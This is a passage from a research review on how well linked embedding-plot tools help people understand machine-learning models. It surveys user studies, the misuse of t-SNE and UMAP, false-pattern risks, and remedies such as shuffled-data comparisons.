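Neither layout was clearly more accurate. On the first task, people covered more classes with DendroMap but made groups that overlapped more. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level, even on one-sided tests (p = 0.089 and 0.062). The largest differences in DendroMap's favour were in estimating proportions and finding wrong labels, but the paper reports no significance tests for these. Completion times did not differ significantly on any task.

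Participants' ratings favored DendroMap more clearly than the task results did. On a seven-point scale, they rated it higher on eight of ten questions, and two of these differences were significant at the 5% level. DendroMap scored 6.05 against 5.15 for detailed analysis, and 6.65 against 5.80 for whether participants would like to use it again. It scored 6.00 against 5.25 for discovering new insights, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The task results give only weak evidence that DendroMap helped people understand the images better, even though the ratings suggest it did.

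A study of this size could easily have missed a real difference in performance, though. When $n$ people each use both tools, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d = \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $d$ is the average difference between the tools divided by the standard deviation of that difference from person to person. With 20 people, $d$ is about 0.63. If the differences follow a normal distribution, this means that about 73% of people would have to do better with one tool than with the other. A smaller advantage would often go unnoticed.

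Everyone saw the thumbnails from the start, so the study compares layouts and does not test whether people need the raw inputs. It also does not show how DendroMap compares with an ordinary t-SNE plot. In a separate calculation on 12 datasets, Bertucci and colleagues found that DendroMap kept more of each image's true nearest neighbours than the t-SNE grid did, but fewer than the original t-SNE plot.

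Bertucci and colleagues also noticed that participants described the groups the classifier got right more specifically with DendroMap than with the grid. With the grid, they mostly mentioned general properties of the dogs, such as size, colour and background, while with DendroMap they also mentioned eyes, hair length and face structure. More specific descriptions may mean better understanding, but nobody checked whether the classifier responds to hair length. As the BERT illusion showed, people can find a specific pattern in a group of similar items and still learn little about the model from it.

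The layout may hardly matter for some tasks. Experimental evidence suggests that people can estimate a classifier's accuracy by looking at images on a scatter plot, and that their estimates are about as good whether or not the plot groups similar images together. If this holds more widely, a shuffled grid of photographs would be a strong alternative to a linked plot.

### Maps for finding one's way

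A map could still help people keep track of what they have looked at. *Ptolemy* (2026) describes a tool that arranges possible analyses of a dataset on a map. Twelve people rated the map and other interfaces, including a tree of text entries, on a seven-point scale. All 12 ranked the map first for seeing which areas they had and had not covered, with an average rating of 5.66. Eleven ranked it first for seeing where they were in the overall analysis. But participants could read the tree immediately, and one liked that "each item in the list had a textual description upfront".

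These opinions are only indirect evidence because they are about a map of analyses, not of a model's embeddings. But they suggest that an experiment on linked plots could count how many of a dataset's known groups each participant visits, as well as how many questions they answer correctly. Someone scrolling through 50,000 photographs in random order cannot tell which kinds they haven't seen yet, but a plot would show them which areas they haven't brushed.

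### A purpose-built tool against a notebook

Boggust and colleagues compared their tool, the Embedding Comparator, with the usual practice of writing and running code in a Jupyter notebook. Fifteen people with experience of embeddings, mostly graduate students, machine-learning engineers and postdoctoral researchers, looked for differences between word embeddings from English books of 1800–1810 and those from books of 1990–2000. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes, split equally between the tool and the notebook, which came with ready-made code for plotting projections and listing a word's nearest neighbours. Seven participants started with the tool and eight with the notebook.

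| Measure | Notebook | Embedding Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first insight | 8 min 13 s | 1 min 16 s |
| Average number of insights | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Average number of theories | 0.3 | 1.7 |

All three differences were statistically significant and much larger than any in the DendroMap study. They don't show the effect of linking alone, because both conditions gave people the plots and the words. Notebook users had to write or adapt code, while the tool had interactive views and a list of words sorted by how much their neighbours had changed, with the most changed at the top. The sorting seems to have mattered most. In the notebook, nine of the 15 tried to guess which words might have changed and then checked their neighbours. One of them said, "because I am Arab, I want to look at [the word] Arab". Another participant contrasted the tool's sorted words with the "randomly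 chosen" ones in the notebook.

Boggust and colleagues counted the insights but did not score them for correctness. The notebook could have produced as many true insights as the tool only if at least 62% of the tool's insights were false. Such a high rate is unlikely here, although more than 60% of findings were false in the experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues. An insight was a remark that a word, or a type of word, had a similar or different representation in the two sets in some meaningful way. The tool calculates this similarity for every word from the embeddings themselves and lists the results, so participants were unlikely to misread it. Seven of them noticed that "aids" had moved from the meaning "help" to the disease, and ten noticed that numbers and religious words had stayed much the same.

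The theories are closer to what people usually mean by understanding, because they try to explain why the embeddings differ. One participant suggested that the newer books might include more scientific texts. Nobody checked whether these theories were true. Boggust and colleagues also counted wanting to see the original data or model to make sense of an insight as a theory. For example, six participants asked which genres the books came from. The raw input in this study was the word, which wasn't enough to explain its position. To explain it, participants would have needed a link to the sentences in which the word occurred.

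### Tools tried on their own

The remaining evaluations had no comparison, so they can't show whether people would have done worse without the tool.

Cavallo and Demiralp tested Praxis, their tool for changing data values and moving dots, with 12 data scientists, ten of whom regularly used projections in their work. The data were the eight development indicators for 34 countries. Each person attempted six tasks. Of the 72 attempts, 65 succeeded without help, six succeeded with help, and one failed. None of the completed tasks took longer than 30 seconds.

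The high completion rate partly reflects what counted as success. One task asked which area of spending Chile should concentrate on to reach a level of development similar to that of Greece, and 11 of the 12 participants completed it without help. They had found the indicator that would move Chile's dot closest to Greece's on the PCA plot, which doesn't show whether spending money on that area would develop the country. Treating the answer as spending advice means drawing a conclusion about the world from the plot, as users also do when they explain a classifier's behaviour from a visual cluster.

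Emblaze can animate the change from one projection to another, drawing trails behind points whose neighbours change a lot, and it suggests groups of points that may be worth examining. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited three researchers, who brought data from their own work and thought aloud while using the tool for two to two and a half hours.

One researcher used it to compare UMAP settings on about 4,900 wines, which involved no deep learning model. Another had trained a network to recognise breast cancer in small patches of mammograms, and made five UMAP plots of 1,500 patches from different random starting positions. The researcher followed a long trail to a patch that was labelled as a lesion but appeared among normal tissue in four of the five plots. After looking at the surrounding patches, the researcher concluded that it was probably normal tissue with the wrong label.

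A dot in the wrong cluster may mean a bad label, a mistake by the model or a fault in the projection, and the plot alone can't show which. Here, the images for the neighbouring dots gave the researcher grounds for choosing between these explanations, though confirming the diagnosis would take a medical expert. Colouring the dots by label would have made the patch stand out in four of the five plots, so it is less certain that someone with only one plot would probably have missed it, as Sivaraman and colleagues argue.

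The third researcher compared four versions of a language model on 5,000 common-sense concepts. The original model grouped phrases such as "blue umbrella" and "yellow ribbon" with colour words, although they are not colours. After further training on facts about the concepts, these phrases were no longer near the colour words. This supported the researcher's existing suspicion that the original model relied too much on shared words. All three researchers thought Emblaze would help them in their work, though each was confused at first by one of its displays.

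The newest evaluations are no stricter than earlier ones. In *PHIPLOT*, Loukojärvi, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) present a web tool for exploring molecules that matter in the atmosphere. They tried it on six people, four from atmospheric chemistry and two from computer science, in sessions of about half an hour. Participants followed a tutorial and did tasks based on it, with help from the interviewer if they got lost. They then rated six statements on a five-point scale and mostly agreed with them.

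Loukojärvi and colleagues conclude from the ratings that users need interaction to make a static projection more meaningful. But none of the six participants worked with a static projection for comparison, so this conclusion rests on the opinions of people who had just learned to use the interactive one. PhiPlot plots molecular fingerprints, which are lists of the chemical fragments in each molecule, so the study also doesn't show whether such plots help people understand deep learning models. PhiPlot also lets chemists drag dots to where they think they belong and then rearranges the others to fit, so the resulting plot will tend to match what the chemist already believed.

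Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *LatentFlow*, which shows how a neural network regroups molecules from layer to layer and during training, and links each group to drawings of its molecules. They evaluated it in two case studies with one computational chemist, who had about seven years of experience and had helped design the tool, meeting with them twice a week for five months. The chemist used it for regular analysis throughout that period, so it was at least a long trial on real problems.

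In the first case study, the network predicted how well molecules dissolve in water. Early in training, its clusters largely separated molecules built around rings from molecules built from chains. By the end, the two types were mixed, and the dots were arranged from low to high solubility. The chemist wanted to know what distinguished a cluster with high predicted solubility from one with low. A summary panel listing the fragments common to each cluster seemed to show only the same difference between chains and rings. The chemist then looked through the molecules one by one and noticed that those in the less soluble cluster were larger and consistently contained halogens such as chlorine. The summary for that cluster had included chlorine, but the chemist picked it out only after seeing the molecules.

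This is the clearest case in the 2026 papers of raw inputs revealing something that a plot and a summary had not, but the finding is still untested. Liu and colleagues mention as background that replacing a hydrogen atom with chlorine in a ring can make a molecule much less soluble, so the chemist may have seen what chemists expect to see. The network may also use some other property that large molecules with halogens happen to share. Editing the molecules and checking how the predictions changed would have helped to settle this.

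In the second case study, the chemist compared two networks that predict how selective a catalyst is, one trained on a single three-dimensional shape of each molecule and the other on several. The chemist searched for a phosphite fragment and highlighted every molecule that contained it. Nearly all of these molecules were in one cluster in the first network, but they were spread over several in the second. This search used the reverse link, from data to plot, which avoids explaining a pattern in the plot after the fact. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering method and the number of clusters can change the groupings.

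### What participants relied on

In several of these studies, something other than the position of the dots helped people most. Almost all of Arendt and colleagues' participants rated the side panel, which contains the search box and the list of nearest neighbours, as the most helpful part of the Embedding Projector. A common strategy was to click on a misclassified dog and check whether its neighbours had the right labels.

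With the Embedding Comparator, 13 of the 15 participants used the search box and 11 brushed a bar chart of similarity scores. Boggust and colleagues don't report any participants brushing the projection, although the researcher in their film-review example did. In Praxis, people relied mainly on lines showing where a dot would go if one indicator changed, using them 59 times, compared with 19 for dragging a dot and 15 for editing a value. All three Emblaze users selected groups with the lasso, but they also relied heavily on groups the tool suggested, especially where the plot had no clear clusters.

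This fits the interviews described earlier, in which practitioners distrusted projections and preferred to look up neighbours. Another possible reason is that Parallel Embeddings, the Embedding Comparator, Emblaze and LatentFlow are all for comparing sets of embeddings. The interesting items in a comparison are the ones that have changed, and people can find these more directly with a list sorted by change than with a lasso. People exploring a single model may use the plot more. The features people use most may also not be the ones that help them most.

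Researchers could test whether the plot itself helps by adding a fourth tool to the three in the proposed experiment on the animal classifier. This tool would have a search box and a list of nearest neighbours with their photographs, but no plot. If people did as well with it as with the linked plot, the benefit would come from comparing similar inputs, and developers could leave out the projection and avoid its distortions.

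### The studies side by side

The table adds two experiments from earlier sections, the comparison of *ExCritique* with a spreadsheet and the tests of the distortion-aware brush.

| Study | People | Comparison | Outcome | What it shows about linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arendt and colleagues | 24 | Parallel Embeddings and the Embedding Projector | better recall on one question, faster in one of two use cases | linking two plots may help; both tools had the photographs |
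| Bertucci and colleagues | 20 | nested boxes and a t-SNE grid | no clear difference in accuracy or time, higher ratings for the boxes | nothing direct; both layouts showed the images |
| Boggust and colleagues | 15 | Embedding Comparator and a notebook | faster first insight, more insights and theories, none scored | a ready-made tool speeds up exploration; sorting may explain most of it |
| *ExCritique* | 16 | linked plot and a spreadsheet | more problems reported with the linked plot | little, because only the linked tool had filters |
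| Jeon and colleagues | 24, in two studies | distortion-aware brush and three older ones | more accurate on distorted plots, but slower | correcting distortion improves selections; all versions showed the images |
| *Ptolemy* | 12 | map and other interfaces | map preferred for keeping one's bearings | indirect; the map showed analyses, not embeddings |
| Cavallo and Demiralp | 12 | none | 65 of 72 tasks completed without help | people can learn to edit values and move dots |
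| Sivaraman and colleagues | 3 | none | a probable labelling error and support for an existing suspicion | raw inputs can help explain an odd dot |
| Loukojärvi and colleagues | 6 | none | mostly favourable ratings | users liked the tool; no deep learning model involved |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | none | a plausible explanation of two clusters | raw inputs can draw attention to what a summary leaves unclear |

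## Why people trust visual patterns too much

Many of the practitioners who spoke to the developers of Emblaze and the Embedding Comparator distrusted projections. Researchers are less cautious in published papers, where they regularly compare distances on plots that don't preserve them. People choosing between plots also tend to favour those with clear shapes. These habits also affect how people use linked plots, because they usually decide which points to select by looking at the plot.

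### How common misuse is

The earlier table of tasks and suitable methods comes from Jeon and colleagues' review of how visual analytics researchers use projections. They found 312 papers published since 2008, the year t-SNE appeared, and kept the 136 that used an existing projection method to analyse data. Of these, 75 (55%) used t-SNE and 31 (23%) used UMAP, although UMAP dates only from 2018. Two coders recorded what each paper used its plots for. Jeon and colleagues counted a method as misused if it didn't suit the task.

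Most papers that looked for clusters, neighbours or outliers used a suitable method. Far fewer did when they compared distances, densities or the separation of classes, mainly because they used t-SNE or UMAP for these tasks too. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse of the four main methods, but authors also misused PCA and MDS about half the time. A well-known guide to reading t-SNE plots appeared in 2016 and one for UMAP in 2019. Jeon and colleagues found much the same pattern when they excluded papers from before each of these years.

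In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Others called their method faithful to the data, fast, popular or good at producing distinct clusters. Some cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves the overall structure of the data, which it does not always do. One paper called t-SNE stable because its optimization is non-convex, but non-convexity is why different starting positions can produce different plots.

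These figures don't measure how many papers reached false conclusions. An author who compares two distances on a UMAP plot may still be right, or may have checked the result another way. The review may also miss errors, because it counts drawing a lasso around a group of dots as a proper use of t-SNE and UMAP, even if the group is a false cluster.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. But they frequently use projections both to find patterns and to confirm them. The review warns that this may lead to bias or spurious interpretations, a problem that switching to PCA does not solve.

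### What practitioners and specialists blame

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use projections in their work. Six were visual analytics researchers, and six came from other fields, such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Five found it hard to choose a final plot because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five did not know how to choose the settings properly. Four had never heard of any method besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell these methods apart.

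Social pressure also influenced which methods participants chose. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method. Five followed colleagues' advice, including one who said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Such advice tends to reinforce itself because each paper that uses a popular method makes it look safer to the next author.

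Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Four had done this without understanding what the settings do. If a user tries ten settings and keeps the plot with the clearest clusters, their clarity is no longer good evidence about the model, because the user selected the plot for it.

Jeon and colleagues then asked eight specialists in projection methods why the warnings had not worked. All eight agreed that misuse persists, which is unsurprising because they were recruited for having written papers on the problem. Two said that even survey papers are too difficult for beginners. Five said that the software for t-SNE and UMAP is so good that other methods seem hard to find and run. Two suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate.

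Jeon and colleagues conclude that practitioners lack both knowledge and the motivation to acquire it. The interviews suggest that motivation may be the harder problem. Software for other methods and for measuring distortion already exists, but an author who expects reviewers to accept UMAP without question has little reason to learn to use that software.

### Can people spot a badly trained network?

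Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, list 45 papers that used t-SNE or UMAP plots to check whether a network had learned the right features. The reasoning is that a well-trained network should represent different kinds of input differently, so they should separate on the plot. (The list is a set of examples, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.)

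To test this reasoning, Draganov and Dohn trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and plotted the embeddings from its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The classifier was more than 90% accurate at three stages and 72% accurate at the other. They showed the t-SNE and UMAP plots for all four stages to colleagues in their department and asked which stage was the least accurate. The colleagues answered correctly about 50% of the time.

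This sounds like a coin toss, but there were four options, so guessing would have produced 25%. If each person either saw the difference or guessed at random, the share $k$ who saw it satisfies

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.5$$

which gives $k = 1/3$. On this reading, the plots did contain some information, but two-thirds of the viewers could not use it.

Even that is uncertain, because the test was informal. Draganov and Dohn don't report how many colleagues took part or how they ran the test. If five out of ten were right, guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If ten out of 20 were right, that chance would be 1.4%. The colleagues all judged the same four stages of one network, and those stages may have been unusually hard or easy to tell apart. The classifier has more layers after the one plotted, so some of its errors may have arisen in those later layers, which the plot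 doesn't show.

The colleagues saw only static plots, so the test doesn't show whether access to the digits would have helped. Anyone who only wants to know how well a network is trained can measure its accuracy on new images, as Draganov and Dohn did. A plot is useful for finding out what kinds of mistakes the network makes.

### The plots people prefer

In *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality* (2023), Morariu, Bibal and colleagues asked 54 people to compare projections of 11 image collections, including handwritten digits, faces, flowers and buildings. Most participants were familiar with projection methods. In each trial, they saw eight projections of the same collection and had 15 points to divide among them, with at most four for any one. They could also mark a projection as bad. The plots showed image thumbnails by default, but participants could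 switch to dots coloured by class.

Participants liked UMAP best overall, followed by t-SNE, with PCA and MDS well behind. But some UMAP settings produced plots that were among the least popular. Participants agreed with one another fairly well. On average, 18.5% of ratings went against the majority, compared with 50% for an even split.

Morariu and colleagues then tried to predict these preferences from two kinds of measure. Some described only the layout, such as how sparse the plot was or how well it separated the classes, while others measured accuracy by comparing the plot with the original pixels. Without the accuracy measures, their models performed only about 2% worse. They concluded that people pay more attention to how the points are arranged than to whether the arrangement is accurate.

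That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. In one of the three models, the most important measure was how well the plot preserved neighbours, which is a measure of accuracy. Layout and accuracy measures can also be correlated, in which case a model that loses one set can make up for it with the other. Pixels are also a poor standard for judging how similar two photographs are. Two pictures of the same flower from different angles may have very different pixels, so a person who wants them close together is not necessarily ignoring accuracy.

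In *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that people choose projections partly for how attractive and eye-catching they are, and give less weight to how faithfully they represent the data. They call this bias "visual interestingness". It was stronger when colours showed the class labels and when people had less time to look.

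Many tools colour the dots by label, and a user who flips through several projections may spend only a few seconds on each. In a study by Morariu and colleagues, participants spent 4% of their time in the coloured view but made 17% of their rating decisions there. They may have used it for a final check, or the colours may have helped them decide quickly. A cautious design would show uncoloured dots first and let users add the label colours after they have examined a few regions.

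### How many regions did the user look at?

Even a user with no preference for pretty plots will find false patterns after looking in enough places. Suppose a user brushes 20 regions, none of which has any real meaning, and each has a 5% chance of seeming meaningful anyway. If the regions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A single false alarm is enough to mislead if the user reports only the most striking region. The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of regions examined. For 20 regions, the threshold becomes 0.25% each, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%.

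People who judge by eye may have a false-alarm rate higher than 5%. In the BERT study described earlier, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets of sentences. At that rate, 20 meaningless regions would produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time. These figures would be lower if the regions overlapped, because they would share many of the same inputs.

Counting the comparisons a user makes by eye is harder than it seems. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comparisons within one view from comparisons between views. A user who brushes one region may first have scanned the whole plot for something interesting, and may have rejected several other plots before that. Counting only the brushed regions misses these earlier comparisons.

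Even when a user looks at only one region, the false-alarm rate is higher than it appears. *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (2018) applies an idea from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken that explains why. If the data had come out differently, the user would have brushed a different region and told a different story about it, so the single test is one of many that could have happened. The paper also cites the statistician John Tukey's warning that it is "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

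Linking makes this problem worse in one respect, because it lets people inspect more regions in the same time. Writing code to fetch the photographs for a region might take several minutes, while drawing a lasso takes a few seconds. People reported more insights with the Embedding Comparator, but this is not purely an advantage, because some of those insights may be false. In an experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues, over 60% of the findings that people reported after exploring data freely were false, though the experiment did not involve embedding plots.

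Some practitioners are aware of the danger. For their survey of visualization and trust, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues received 27 questionnaire replies from people who work with machine learning. Most respondents were enthusiastic about using visualization to increase trust in models, but one warned that letting users steer a model's training visually might lead them to "fish" for the results they want.

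### Does linking expose false patterns or make them convincing?

The case for linking is that raw inputs can contradict a plot. Researchers selected the tangled clusters that MOMENT had produced from a series with four segments and found that most of the clusters covered the whole series. The thumbnails also revealed problems to some of Morariu and colleagues' participants. One said of a plot of faces, "clustered by people, not emotions". Others noticed that a plot had sorted its pictures only by brightness or background colour. Coloured dots might have suggested that something was wrong, but the images showed what the projection had sorted by.

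*DimBridge* (2024) presents a tool that describes a pattern selected in a plot by rules about the original data, such as a range of values for one or more variables. The paper argues that connecting the plot to the data in this way makes false discoveries less likely. This is reasonable, but the paper evaluates the tool with one expert, who found it helpful, and does not count false discoveries.

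Morariu and colleagues are confident that the thumbnails would have exposed any attractive but misleading plot, and they even ask whether a projection can show meaningful clusters that don't exist in the original data. They did not test this assumption, and the theorems on exaggerated clusters give reason to doubt it. The short trousers in the *dtour* example are probably a counterexample, because every picture in that doubtful cluster showed the same kind of garment.

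Whether viewing the raw inputs exposes a projection error depends on the kind of error. If the projection puts unrelated inputs together, the user sees a mixed set and has a good chance of noticing. If it exaggerates the gap around a group of similar inputs, or cuts a continuum into pieces, the inputs in each cluster really do look alike, so viewing them makes the false cluster more convincing.

Suppose a user examines 100 real clusters and 100 false ones, and most of the false ones are of the exaggerated kind:

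| What the examples look like | Real clusters | False clusters | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| alike | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| mixed | 5 | 20 | 20% |

With these invented numbers, a mixed set of examples lowers the chance that the cluster is real from 50% to 20%, while a coherent set raises it only to 54%, because false clusters usually look coherent too. A user who sees 12 matching photographs and becomes 90% sure the cluster is real has trusted the pattern too much, even though the photographs are genuine and the description fits them.

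If most false clusters instead came from unrelated inputs landing together, so that only 20 of the 100 looked coherent, seeing a coherent set would raise the chance that the cluster is real to 83%. The benefit of linking therefore depends partly on the projection. PCA can't stretch distances, so its typical error is to place different inputs on top of one another, which people can detect by looking at the raw inputs. t-SNE and UMAP also produce this error, but they exaggerate separation as well, and people can't detect that from the raw inputs.

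Technical training may not stop people from reading too much into a coherent explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. They found that data scientists often over-trusted and misused two popular tools for explaining models. One was a type of model whose prediction is a sum of separate effects, which users can plot one by one. The other was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. This evidence is indirect because neither tool is an embedding plot, but both tools, like linked plots, show real information about a model in a form that is easy to over-interpret.

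Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Researchers could do so in the experiment proposed earlier by including clusters known to be false, some with mixed contents and some with coherent contents, and asking participants how sure they are that each cluster is real. If linking helps as its supporters expect, participants should become less confident in the mixed clusters. A rise in confidence in the coherent ones would show that linking also does harm.

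### Showing the distortion on the plot

One remedy is to mark where the plot is unreliable. Jeon and colleagues recommend this as the last step of a routine for avoiding misuse, after choosing a task, a suitable method and good settings. Existing software can mark poorly projected points. The experiments with the distortion-aware brush are encouraging, because participants selected clusters more accurately on distorted plots when the program moved points according to their true neighbours.

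Most distortion displays require more work from the user than that brush does. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* points out that colouring the dots by their true distance from one chosen item shows only local information, and that it isn't clear in advance whether this helps analysis. The user has to choose the right items to point at, remember the results and combine them into a judgement about the whole region.

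A display based on neighbour ranks might mark a false cluster as reliable, because the ranks can be correct even when the plot exaggerates a gap. For a brushed region, it would be more useful to print two embedding-space distances beside the thumbnails: the average within the selection and the average to the nearest inputs outside it. If they are 100.0 and 100.5, the user can see that the gap on the plot means little.

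### Comparing with shuffled data

A user can also test how often they would find patterns by chance. The program could keep the dots in place but shuffle the photographs among them, so that each region contains a random selection. If the user can still describe what the photographs have in common in three of ten shuffled regions, then they would find a pattern by chance in roughly three of ten regions. The user must not know whether the photographs have been shuffled, or the comparison would be invalid.

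Real regions will look more coherent than shuffled ones even when the clusters are false, because neighbouring inputs in a real embedding nearly always have something in common. To test the separation between clusters, the program needs artificial embeddings that have no clusters but are otherwise similar to the real ones. It could draw them from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings, then project them with the same method and settings.

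The program could then show the real plot among 19 artificial ones. Someone who has not seen the real plot has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out by luck, which matches the usual 5% significance threshold. If the artificial plots have equally distinct clusters, distinctness is not evidence of anything. If the real plot stands out, the data have some structure that a bell-shaped distribution lacks, but that structure may not be the clusters the user had in mind.

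The general argument for such tests, from Savvides and colleagues, is that visual tools show users many patterns with no guarantee that any of them is more than noise. Shuffled comparisons have not yet been tested as a way to reduce over-trust in linked embedding plots. They would slow people down, and the users who most need them may be the least likely to run them.

### Keeping a record before testing

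Writing a claim down before testing it, as in the procedure for the snow region, prevents the user from adjusting the claim to fit the results. A tool could enforce this by plotting only half of the inputs and unlocking the rest after the user saves a description of a region. Rare inputs become harder to find, however, since only half of them are on the plot.

Holding data back may not always be necessary. Zgraggen and colleagues show that a statistical correction can achieve results similar to those from a separate validation dataset if it accounts for every comparison the user made, including those that led to no insight. A linked tool could record each lasso selection automatically, which users are unlikely to do themselves. But its log would not include regions that a user glanced at and ignored, so the correction would still be too lenient.

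*The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* suggests another approach, regularization, which pulls extreme results towards the average, especially when they rest on little data. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of all photographs but on 8 of the 10 in a small region. One simple version adds 20 imaginary photographs with the overall error rate, two of them wrong:

$$\frac{8 + 2}{10 + 20} \approx 33\%$$

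The same calculation for a region with 400 errors in 500 photographs gives 77%, close to the raw figure of 80%. If the tool ranks regions by the adjusted rate, tiny regions no longer fill the top of the list just because their error rates vary more. The user doesn't have to count how many times they have looked at the data, but someone has to choose how strongly to adjust the rates.

Tools can also show the uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues found in their experiment with paid decisions that showing uncertainty can improve decisions and lead to fewer false discoveries than not correcting for the number of comparisons. In a linked plot, if nine of 12 photographs sampled from a region show dogs, the tool could print "75% dogs (43–95%)" instead of "75% dogs". Tools can calculate such intervals for shares and averages, but not for the user's explanation of why the photographs belong together.

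### Letting software choose the projection

Automation could keep users from choosing projection settings because they like the resulting plot. In *Dataset-Adaptive Dimensionality Reduction for Reliable and Efficient Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how complex a dataset's structure is before projecting it, and using the result to guide the search for a method and settings. Their main aims are to make the projection more accurate and avoid wasted computation, but such a search also uses a stated criterion instead of the user's visual judgment.

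The choice of what to optimize is therefore crucial. DumbleDR, a tool by Morariu and colleagues, ranks projections by how much people are likely to prefer them. This may help users find readable plots, but if people prefer striking plots to faithful ones, the tool will recommend striking plots. Optimizing neighbour preservation avoids that problem but can still give a high rank to a plot with exaggerated gaps.

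Jeon and colleagues, in their paper on misuse, also warn that if software makes every choice, users have less reason to learn what a projection preserves and become worse at recognizing a bad one. Even the best available plot is distorted, so users still need that knowledge to interpret a region. They suggest that the software flag settings that look unsuitable and give more help to users who know less, but leave the final choice to the user. They admit that it is hard to estimate how much a user knows, and that the right balance between automation and control is still unknown.

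A linked tool could apply the same idea to interpretation. When a user selects two distant clusters on a UMAP plot, for example, it could display a warning that the gap between them is unreliable, along with their distance in embedding space. The user would see the warning when about to make the mistake, without needing to have read a published guide beforehand.
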